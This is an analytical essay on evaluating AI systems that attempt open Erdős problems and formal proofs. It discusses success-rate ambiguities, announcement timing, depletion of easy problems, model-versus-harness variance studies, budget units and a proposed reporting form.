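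Someone writing a headline could accurately give this run's success rate as either 31.5% (63 of the 200 gradable answers) or 0.3%.

The count fell from 63 to 13 mostly because Aletheia misread problems. Fifty answers were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask, often because the wording had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had told Aletheia which conventions Bloom's site uses. The prompt is partly at fault, and the same model might do better in a later run that included the conventions. Anyone who compared the two runs without seeing the prompts would credit the improvement to whichever model the second run used.

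In five of the 13 meaningful answers, Aletheia identified a solution that was already in print. In three more, it produced its own proof, but the team later found an earlier one. The remaining five results appeared to be new, with two solving a whole problem and three solving part of one. Other accounts of the run classify four of the 13 as new and nine as old. The count of new solutions was once nine, but fell as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. The team's own experts judged that none of the five deserved its own research paper and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students.

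We still don't know from the sweep how many correct proofs the model wrote. The team had too few experts to read every answer, so it relied on the checker to discard 488 of them, and any correct proofs among those were not counted. The count of thirteen therefore depends on both the model and the checker, and a better checker could raise it without any change to the model.

Even testing systems on all 700 problems gives an imprecise comparison when successes are this rare. Suppose a second system tried the same problems and found ten new solutions where Aletheia found five. That would be only weak evidence that the second system was better, because if two equally good systems found 15 solutions between them, chance would split them 10 to 5, or more unevenly, about 30% of the time.

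Several figures from that winter are close to 2%, but an analyst shouldn't treat them as measurements of the same quantity. Tao estimated that current tools could solve 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help, which is a share of problems. The database's 1% to 2% is a share of logged attempts, and some problems may have been attempted several times. Aletheia's 1.9% includes solutions that it only located. All three figures indicate that most attempts failed.

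### The date of an attempt and the date of its announcement

Aletheia's sweep ended on 9 December, two days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, but the paper appeared on 29 January, seven weeks after the release. A chart of announcement dates would place Aletheia's results in the winter cluster, and a reader might mistakenly count them as part of a wave that GPT-5.2 had started.

This matters most for Problem 397. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia had already found the same simple counterexample that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced in January. If so, the solution did not need GPT-5.2. Other people independently obtained four more of Aletheia's 13 answers between the sweep and the paper's publication. The evidence for the earlier date is in DeepMind's internal logs, which outsiders have to take on trust. A public timestamp would have been stronger evidence.

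Laboratories can also create a cluster by choosing when to publish. Suppose a laboratory's internal models solve two problems a month. If it saves four months of solutions for a product launch instead of announcing each one immediately, the public sees nothing for months and then eight solutions in one day, all apparently due to the new product.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The conjecture concerns graphs, which are points joined by lines. The conjecture is that if no single line is the only link between two parts of a graph, you can choose a set of closed loops that covers every line exactly twice. The new proof needs at most eight loops. It is short and combines methods that people had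 already tried.

OpenAI also published the prompt, which shows what else went into the result. It let the model divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, and told it not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. An earlier model given the same 64 agents and eight hours might also have found the proof, and anyone with access to an older model can test this with the published prompt.

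Sutherland also suspects that a reputation for difficulty can keep people away from a problem, so that an easy proof goes unnoticed for decades. If he is right, the conjecture's age is weak evidence of how much better GPT-5.6 Sol is than its predecessors, and an earlier model might have been able to prove it.

The October 2026 results, by contrast, were published before the model was released, so a launch doesn't explain their date. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits them to "an internal frontier model" and links that phrase to OpenAI's earlier announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September the company had already claimed to have solved more than 100 problems, without listing them. A chart of publication dates would therefore put all the results in October, although at least some of the work was older.

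A group of results in the release is not the same as a solved problem, although *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, describes the 372 groups as 372 open problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a group can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, which is why there are nearly twice as many manuscripts as groups. OpenAI says the results either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

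OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, about five times Aletheia's rate for meaningful answers and 13 times its rate for new ones. A large part of that difference could be real progress, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the problem lists were different and OpenAI's count includes partial progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the results it judged significant enough, so its count may leave out correct but minor answers that DeepMind would have included. DeepMind had also searched the literature and asked outside experts before it settled on 13, whereas when OpenAI's results appeared, mathematicians were only beginning to check them.

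The number of attempts had grown too. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems after its models reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. Some of the surge in solutions therefore came from posing more problems. An older model might have solved a few of the 4,000 problems if anyone had tried it on them.

Two more fields, the model version and the harness, are unclear for this release. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the September claim as covering "less than a month of training", which suggests that the network may still have been changing while it solved the problems. The harness is unclear because "the internal model solved it" covers two very different systems. OpenAI says that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the October results, while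 the Navier–Stokes solution took a swarm of 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing.

### Why a better model can solve fewer problems

The first broad search of a list finds the easiest solutions, leaving harder ones for later searches. This *depletion* can lower the success rate even as models improve.

Suppose a list has 700 open problems, of which 20 are easy, 100 are moderately hard and 580 are out of reach. Three models, each better than the last, take turns trying every remaining problem once.

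| | Chance on an easy problem | Chance on a moderate problem | Expected solutions on the full list | Expected solutions in its turn | Success rate in its turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 1% | 13 | 13 of 700 | 1.9% |
| Second model | 90% | 3% | 21 | 10 of 687 | 1.5% |
| Third model | 98% | 6% | 26 | 7 of 677 | 1.0% |

On the full list, the third model would solve twice as many problems as the first. Because it goes last, its success rate is only about half the first model's. Someone who followed the published rates would conclude that the models were getting worse.

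The comparison is fair if both models attempt the same problems. On a second attempt at the 687 remaining problems, the first model would be expected to solve about six, compared with ten for the second. It would probably solve fewer, because the easy problems it failed to solve the first time are likely to be harder than other easy problems.

The real list was probably vulnerable to this. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could easily have settled any of them. Their paper also allows a crude estimate of how many such problems there were. At the end of January it listed eight problems that language models had fully and autonomously solved, excluding rediscoveries and partial results. Aletheia had solved two of them, 652 and 1051. Others had solved seven, including 652, after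 Aletheia's sweep.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next, and the same method gives a rough estimate of how many of the 700 problems were within reach. The other solvers solved one of Aletheia's two problems. If they also solved half of all the problems within reach, their seven solutions imply a total of about 14, or 2% of the 700. An overlap of one problem is far too small for a reliable estimate, and the true number could be several times larger. The estimate is also probably too low, because the method assumes that both groups drew at random and both were more likely to solve the easiest problems. Still, if only a few dozen problems were within reach, solvers working at the pace of January 2026 would soon run out.

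A better model can solve problems that earlier models could not, so the supply of solvable problems can grow again after it shrinks. Between August and late October 2026, people and AI systems solved a quarter of Epoch AI's 68 hard problems. Whether the count of solutions rises or falls depends on whether models improve faster than the easy problems run out.

Recorded failures become more valuable as a list of problems is used up. If a new system solves a problem that several well-documented sweeps failed to solve, something about the system is probably better, whereas a solution to an untried problem may show only that somebody finally tried it. Six of the seven problems that other people solved after Aletheia's sweep, including 281 and 728, had been on its list, and Aletheia had produced no confirmed solution to any of them. GPT-5.2 may explain the later solutions, but its users also had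 their own prompts, could give feedback and could try again, and nobody recorded enough to separate these causes.

### A minimal reporting form

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI set up in September 2026, urged companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. For the October release, OpenAI disclosed the number of problems attempted and an average amount of computing. It withheld the prompts and the computing used on each problem, according to Engadget, and it did not name the model.

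Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose a broader standard in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao co-wrote. They argue that evaluators should assess the whole "versioned workflow", meaning the model together with its tools, settings, resources and human interventions as they were at the time. They also distinguish rechecking a finished Lean proof from rerunning the process that produced it. Rechecking can confirm that the proof is sound, but not which part of the system was responsible for it. To find that out, somebody has to rerun the process with one part changed, so they need to know what the parts were.

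The form below is about the shortest that would allow this.

| Field | What to write down | What it makes testable |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Exact statement, conventions and source | Whether two systems faced the same task, and whether the answer fits the intended question |
| Model | Fixed version, with its reasoning setting | Whether replacing only the model changes the result |
| Harness | Tools, number of agents, checker, stopping rule | Whether an older model does as well in the same software |
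| Prompt | Full text, including follow-ups | Whether the wording made the difference |
| Budget | Tokens, cost, time and number of tries, failures included | Whether more computing explains the gain, and what a solution really costs |
| Human help | Who chose the problem, gave hints or repaired the proof | Whether the system can repeat the result alone |
| Date of attempt | Start and end, with a public timestamp | Whether the ability existed before a release |
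| Date of announcement | First public claim | Whether publishers held results back for a launch |
| Outcome | Failed, unreviewed, partial or accepted, and who judged it | The success rate, and how far it depends on pending reviews |
| Prior literature | Closest known results and the date of the last search | Whether the solution is new, and whether the model could have seen it |

Someone who fills in the form only after a success will have no record of the failures. The user should open an entry before the model starts and keep it even if nothing comes of the attempt. For a sweep, this takes little extra work because the model, harness, prompt and budget are usually the same throughout. The team can write them down once and then add a line for each problem, most of which will be marked "failed".

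## Running each model in each harness

A full record of an attempt includes both the model and the harness, so someone else can change one and keep the other. In a *crossed design*, testers run each model in each harness on the same tasks. If every combination gets the same number of runs, the choice of model is uncorrelated with the choice of harness. This avoids the problem that makes release dates poor evidence, which is that models and harnesses can change around the same time.

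The smallest grid runs two models in each of two harnesses, four cells in all. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* as the minimum for separating the model's effect from the harness's. They argue that a ranking of models from a single harness is valid only for that harness.

### How to build the grid

Testers first fix the tasks, the scoring rule and the budget, because a difference in any of them would end up in the comparison. They then have to decide where the model stops and the harness begins. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures, C, U and T. On each turn,

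context = C(state)

action ~ model(context)

(observation, new state) ~ U(state, action)

The state includes the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. C selects which parts of the state the model sees. The model responds with an action, such as a search or an edit, and U carries it out, collects the result and updates the state. The loop repeats until T ends it. The model appears only in the middle line, so a tester can replace it and keep C, U and T, or replace them and keep the model.

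The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The same model can respond differently to the same context, so one run per cell is not enough. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in total. Anyone can download the trained network of an open-weight model, so the team could run all five on its own servers. The harnesses included Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. Each run had a one-hour limit.

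The team kept most of the harnesses' default settings but changed a few that would have prevented the harnesses from finishing. For example, ZeroClaw normally withdraws its tools after about 11 steps, and the team raised that limit to 200. Keeping the original limit would probably have made the measured harness effect larger, so the results of even a careful grid depend on such choices.

### Splitting the variation

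For each run of each pair, Wang and colleagues average the score over the tasks and write it as a sum:

*score* = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average of the whole grid, α is how far the model's average is from μ, and β is how far the harness's average is from μ. The interaction, γ, is what remains of a model-harness pair's average after subtracting μ, α and β. The remaining term, ε, is how far a single run is from its pair's average.

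Four cells from their results show how this works. The model does clerical tasks, such as resolving an insurance denial, on simulated hospital and insurer websites. The scores are the percentage of tasks completed.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 26% |

Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with Qwen3.6-35B gains 42 points in Codex but only 21 in Claude Code. Moving from Codex to Claude Code gains 26 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 for Qwen3.6-35B. The interaction measures how much the model effect depends on the harness, which here is 21 points.

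In the formula, μ is 28.75, α is ±15.75, β is ±7.75 and γ is ±5.25. When every cell has the same number of runs, the squares of α, β and γ add up to the total variation, so each accounts for a definite share of it. Leaving out run-to-run noise, the model accounts for 74% of the variation in these four cells, the harness for 18% and the interaction for 8%. The shares for the whole grid of 25 pairs are as follows.

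| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Websites | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the model accounted for the largest share of the variation, but the harness and the interaction between model and harness together accounted for about a quarter. The interaction was nearly as large as the harness effect. Noise was largest in the data workflows, where the best pair of model and harness completed only about a tenth of the tasks. Success rates on open Erdős problems are even lower, so testing each model in each harness on those problems would require many repeats to estimate the model, harness and interaction shares reliably.

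These percentages reflect how much the tested models differed from one another and how much the tested harnesses did. The "57.5% model" figure does not mean that 57.5% of last year's progress came from models, because adding one very weak model to the grid would raise the model's share without changing that progress.

Much of the harness effect came from whether a run ended with an answer. On calculations and patient histories, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses for the same model. With Qwen3.6-35B, for example, ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit in 50 of its 96 calculation runs. On the questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons.

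The team also built its own harness and switched off one part at a time, which shows where interactions between model and harness come from. One part kept a written plan and showed it to the model on every turn. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B scored 18 points lower on the websites and its median run shrank from about 176 turns to 63, while Qwen3.6-35B's score there did not drop. In another test, the team hid the tools behind a search function. Qwen3.6-35B kept calling the tools directly by name, the harness rejected the calls, and on calculations the model used three times as many tokens for the same score.

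### Studies that found large harness effects

Zhang and colleagues chose three models close together on a coding leaderboard and ran them on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They ran each model in three versions of a harness. The minimal version had no retries or checks. The improved version compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full version also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Each percentage is the average of two runs.

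| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal to the full version adds 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other models. The best and worst models in any one column are at most 5 points apart. When we split the variation among these nine averages as before, the harness accounts for 88%, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. In the medical study, the model accounted for by far the largest share.

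The ranking of the models also changes from one harness to another. Zhang and colleagues compare two models in two harnesses at a time and find that the ranking reverses in six of nine comparisons. That count is fragile because three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

They also cite figures from a leaderboard kept by the vendor Morph. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The top six models in the standard harness scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, so changing the harness raised one model's score by about twice the gap between the first and sixth models. But public harnesses differ in many ways at once, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. And because these figures cover only one model in both harnesses, they can't show whether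 the other five would have gained as much from Claude Code.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found a larger gap between harnesses on general-purpose tasks. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The first harness was a plain loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan before using any tools. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and planned three attempts per question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst.

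That figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software defect that mostly affected the two harnesses with planners. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The plain loop also had a web browser where the others had a search function. Tools are part of the harness, so the gap is still a harness effect, but it may have little to do with planning.

These gaps are also biased upwards, because the difference between the best and worst of three scores cannot be negative. If three harnesses were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the expected gap would still be about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gaps were 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones, so they may be mostly noise. Claude Haiku 4.5's gaps of 20 points or more are much harder to explain as noise.

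### Studies that found small ones

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. In nearly every domain they tested, scores varied more between models than between harnesses. They ran three models, each in the same two harnesses, across eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions, for more than 25,000 runs in an environment called Corral.

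They then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability, which they had estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the domain and scope of the task accounted for 30.1%. The harness mattered very little, accounting for only 1.5%. We can't compare these figures directly with the medical shares, because they include differences between tasks. Wang and colleagues exclude those differences by splitting the variation separately for each kind of task. The 41.4% also covers only one estimated trait of the model.

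A second experiment gave the models much stronger help than a harness usually does. The team put part of an earlier successful run into the model's context before a new attempt. On more routine work, such as training a program to predict the properties of materials, one or two steps from that run were enough to beat the usual score. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, the model improved only if it received nearly the entire solution. A better harness around the same model would probably not have helped much on these tasks.

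Other work suggests the same. Starace cites Gringras (2026), who found that harnesses had small effects on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same, and Ndzomga (2026), who compared 33 harnesses and found that scores shifted but the ranking of systems remained stable. Wang and colleagues cite Vats and Golev (2026), who reported coding tasks on which the choice of harness changed cost a great deal but accuracy only slightly.

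Their own results also contain some evidence for this side, because choosing between the best two harnesses seldom made a measurable difference. They compared the best harness with the second best for each of the five models on each of the four kinds of task. The lead was clearly larger than chance in only two of these 20 cases, both of them Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Why they disagree

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Larger influence |
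|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Five existing products | 107 medical tasks | Model |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three of very different ability | Two simple loops | Eight scientific domains | Model, by far |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three closely matched | Three versions, weak to strong | 100 software bugs | Harness, by far |
| Starace | Five, from small to flagship | Three, one with different tools | 139 general questions | Depends on the model |

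The range of models tested probably explains most of the disagreement. Corral included an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and a September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models of nearly equal strength. For the long patient histories, Wang and colleagues divided the variance from changing the harness by the variance from changing the model. The ratio was 0.64 with all five models, but 1.45 with only the three main ones. Leaving out two models therefore made the harness the larger influence, although the tasks and harnesses were the same.

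GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came out four months apart. In that respect, the question about the winter's Erdős solutions is like comparing closely matched coding models, where even a modest change of harness could affect the results more than the change of model.

The size of the effect also depends on the quality of the harnesses. Few people would choose Zhang and colleagues' minimal version, and including it exaggerates the effect. Without it, the gains from the harness are 9, 5 and 1.5 points, but the harness still accounts for 71% of the remaining variation because the models are so similar. Corral's two harnesses were both simple loops, so they could not differ much.

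A harness can also hide real differences between models by doing the work itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a benchmark in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 in it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also checked only the form of the answer, so invented records got the same mark as correct ones. When the team left the decisions to the models and compared the records with the truth, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974, and neither change was enough on its own.

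How much a harness matters also depends on the task and on how much context the model can use. Long tasks fill up the model's context, so the harness has to select what to keep. In one test, Wang and colleagues limited each request to about 65,000 tokens and stopped their harness from summarising old material. Qwen3.6-35B's score on the websites fell from 44% to about 5%. The existing products, which could use the models' full context windows, summarised in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarising could explain little of the difference between them.

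### AlphaProof Nexus

Among the Erdős results, AlphaProof Nexus comes closest to a crossed design. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes four versions of this Google DeepMind system. In the basic agent, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently on a Lean file that contains the statement and a gap for the proof. After each edit, Lean checks the file and returns any errors. If a session ends without a proof, the model writes down what it has learned and starts again from those notes.

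The full agent has two additions. It can pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, a separate system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean. It also keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs, which copies of a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare and rank so that work can continue on the promising ones. The other two versions have one addition each, so the four agents cover every combination of the two additions with the same main model.

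The team first ran the full agent on all 353 open Erdős statements available in Lean, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per statement. It proved nine, or 2.5%. These nine statements come from seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts each, and some of the statements are variants of the main question. The team had chosen the full agent because, at the planning stage, simpler loops had not done well on competition problems.

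Afterwards the team ran all four agents on the nine solved statements. The basic agent proved all nine. The full agent's additions made it two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, which were among the hardest. On most of the others for which the team gives details, the additions made it cost roughly twice as much as the simpler versions.

The team also ran two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in the basic agent. Neither proved any of the nine statements. On this set, using a weaker model reduced the score from nine to zero, while removing the harness's additions did not reduce it. AlphaProof working alone also proved none. The team did not report running the smaller models in the full agent, so we don't know whether a better harness could have made up for a weaker model.

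These nine statements were in the test only because the full agent had already proved them, so the basic agent's results on them don't show how it would do on the whole list. The test left out anything that only the basic agent could prove. If the basic agent could prove even 1% of the other 344 statements, its total would be about 12. It might also prove fewer than nine in a new run through the whole list, since it had 100 attempts at each statement in the later test. A fair comparison would require running both agents on all 353 statements with the same budget.

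Nobody has published such a grid, probably because of the cost. Running two models in two harnesses, with three repeats on each of 353 statements, would take 4,236 runs. At $300 per run, the total would be about $1.3 million, and the many runs that fail may cost more than $300 each.

### h1 and the value of a good simple loop

At the end of October, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues asked in *h1* (2026) whether elaborate proof systems had seemed necessary only because researchers compared them with poor simple ones. Their harness, also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file in small steps, compiles the file after every edit, and offers tools for searching the library of known theorems. When a checker rejects the proof, a model summarises the progress and the work continues from there. The harness gives the model no instructions for dividing up the problem.

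They tested h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the statements that AlphaProof Nexus had proved. On five of them, a single attempt with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full AlphaProof Nexus agent succeeded 76% of the time at $317 per success, and three attempts with its basic agent succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191 per success. On the sixth, problem 125, all 16 attempts with h1 failed when Lean timed out, so AlphaProof Nexus, the more elaborate system, still did better on that problem.

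If the full agent succeeds only 76% of the time on statements it has already proved, repeating the original sweep would probably miss one or two of the nine and might find others instead. If a new model solved one more problem than the old one, the difference would be well within that variation.

The clearest reversal in ranking comes from 100 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase, another simple loop, but better in h1 on an equal budget. With $20 per problem in each harness, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 problems in AxProverBase and 69 in h1. AxProverBase makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, and 42% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid reference to the library, a mistake that h1 rules out.

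Holding harness h1 fixed also shows the effect of changing the model. On 100 research problems whose solutions were already known, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66 proofs with a limit of $25 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same number with less than $9. Because the harness was the same, the saving comes from the model and its price.

Another of the paper's comparisons is less conclusive. With Claude Opus 4.7, MerLean, a more elaborate harness than h1, proved ten of 23 graduate-level theorems, and h1 proved nine. With the newer Opus 4.8, h1 proved 13, which Moalla and colleagues present as the model overcoming the harness gap. But the paper gives no result for MerLean with Opus 4.8, and they expect that it would improve too. The results therefore show that the newer model does better in h1, but not how the two harnesses would compare when both use it.

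Moalla and colleagues also built h1 themselves and knew how to get the most out of it. They reran AxProverBase and Claude Code with the same models but took the AlphaProof Nexus figures from DeepMind's paper. A comparison by someone with no stake in any of these systems would be more convincing.

### What counts as an equal budget

In a fair comparison, every combination of model and harness gets the same budget, but testers have to decide whether to measure that budget in attempts, tokens, money or time. Each choice can favour a different combination.

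Comparing harnesses on the same number of attempts favours the one that does the most work per attempt. Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a network of smaller results, can revise its plan up to 16 times in one attempt. AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work in one attempt. Papers on both systems report their results as single attempts, but Moalla and colleagues point out that the amounts of computing used may differ greatly.

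Tokens differ in price, so they are a less objective measure than they seem. A token that the model writes can cost 100 times as much as one it rereads from the provider's cache. In h1, between 74% and 94% of the input came from the cache, compared with at most 0.5% in AxProverBase. Testers who match total tokens therefore penalise h1 for rereading its notes cheaply, while those who count only the tokens that the model writes ignore the rereading altogether.

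Comparing systems by cost accounts for these differences, which is why both AlphaProof Nexus and h1 do it. But a price cut can change the result even when the model and the harness stay the same. The same budget also buys more attempts from a cheaper model, so Gemini 3 Flash's win over Opus 4.5 in h1 might not hold if both models used the same number of tokens. Some parts of a system also have no public price. DeepMind left AlphaProof out of its cost charts and estimated its cost separately at about $60 per problem.

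A time limit favours systems that run many copies in parallel, and providers with fast servers. Within four hours, MerLean proved nine of the 23 theorems with Opus 4.7 and h1 proved eight. But MerLean cost about $101 per theorem proved, compared with $18 for h1, so h1 might well come out ahead if both had the same budget.

Whatever the unit, the total has to include failed attempts. The total for OpenAI's August results should have included them too. DeepMind's cost figures cover only the groups of attempts that led to a proof. Because h1 succeeded in 82.5% of its attempts on the five Erdős statements, including failures raises its average cost only from $121 to $138. For a sweep of open problems, where about 98% fail, the difference would be much larger.

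Testers can avoid choosing a single budget by recording the cost as each run proceeds and publishing the success rate at many spending limits. One system may lead at $50 and another at $300, and a comparison at only one limit would miss that difference.

### A common harness or each model's own

Companies may object that a common harness is unfair to their models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model itself, and may develop the model and its harness together. A model that has learned to work with one set of tools may do badly with another, for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Neutral testers also worry that a company's harness might favour its own models. For this reason, *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026),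 a benchmark of how well models can build a harness, uses the open-source OpenCode instead of Claude Code or Codex.

The evidence is mixed on whether models do better in their own company's harness. Moving to Anthropic's Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points. But Opus 4.8 proved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems in Claude Code and 83 in h1. In the medical study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did better in Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex on all four kinds of task. A company's harness may suit its model on the work the harness was designed for, often software, and do less well on other work.

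Testers can answer the objection by reporting two scores for each model, one in a common harness and one in the best harness known for that model. The common-harness score shows what changes when users replace the model and keep their software, while the best-harness score shows what each model can do with software that suits it. On the medical study's website tasks, the two comparisons rank Google's Gemma4-26B and GPT-OSS-120B in opposite orders. With Codex as the common harness, Gemma4-26B scores 11% and GPT-OSS-120B scores zero. In their best harnesses, Gemma4-26B still scores 11%, but GPT-OSS-120B scores 26%. Someone who saw only the Codex results would choose Gemma4-26B, which is the better choice only if they have to use Codex.

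The second score will partly reflect luck if testers try five harnesses and report the highest result. With five equally good harnesses and a standard error of 5 points on each score, the highest will be almost 6 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

They also need to spend similar effort on each model. Starace notes that METR, which measures time horizons, spent two to three weeks of engineering work tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and did less for the rest. A new model usually gets this attention because people want to know what it can do. The best-known harness for an older model may date from the month of its release. If so, the comparison wrongly attributes a year of software improvements to the new model.

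## Giving older models the problems the new one solved

Running a full grid on open problems is expensive because nearly every run fails. A cheaper test gives an older model the problems that a new model is credited with solving, with the same statements, harness, budget and number of tries. To keep the older model from looking up the answer, testers cut it off from the internet or let it search only papers from before the solution appeared. Jiang and colleagues warn that comparisons between generations of models must account for changes in training data, prompts, tools, contamination controls and budget. The re-test holds all of these fixed except the training data, which is part of the model.

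If the older model solves the problem even once, and the answer hadn't leaked to it, the new model wasn't necessary. Perhaps nobody had tried the older one on that problem, or not with such a good harness. One success doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because the older one might succeed once in 20 tries and the new one every time.

A failure is harder to interpret. The older model may lack the ability, the harness may suit it badly, or the failure may be bad luck. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 50% chance of failing one try, but only a 3% chance of failing five in a row. If it solves the problem only 10% of the time, testers need 29 straight failures before the chance of such a run drops below 5%. At $300 a try, 29 tries cost $8,700 for one model on one problem.

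### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's benchmark of hard Erdős problems from those still open on his site, so the selection did not depend on who later solved them. He included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August.

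Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. All five used the same harness, which provided Lean, Python and an algebra program, and let them keep notes and delegate work to subagents. The harness had no internet connection, but the models could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A model had to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so the wording did not reveal which was true.

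GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

One of Astra's solutions was a proof for Problem 126, which is about how many primes divide at least one of the sums you get by adding *n* different whole numbers in pairs. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that this count grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. The strongest of Astra's several proofs shows that it grows at least as fast as √*n*.

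The other was a disproof for Problem 74, about graphs that are nearly two-colourable. A graph is two-colourable if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins points of the same colour. Suppose that every *n*-point part of a graph becomes two-colourable once a few lines are removed, and that the number of removals allowed grows with *n*. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly that number grows. Astra proved that three colours suffice if the number grows slowly enough.

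A pricing error complicates the comparison. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's harness calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, so the attempts that hit the $300 limit had cost between $545 and $572. Epoch recalculated every cost from the token counts and counted a solution only if it cost no more than $300 at the real prices. This excluded Astra's disproof of Problem 1, which had cost $405.

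The recalculation could not correct the spending figures Astra saw during the run. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left, and Astra paced its work accordingly. Epoch acknowledges that Astra might have behaved differently with the right figure. It might have hurried and missed one of its two solutions, or dropped a side issue and finished a third solution in time.

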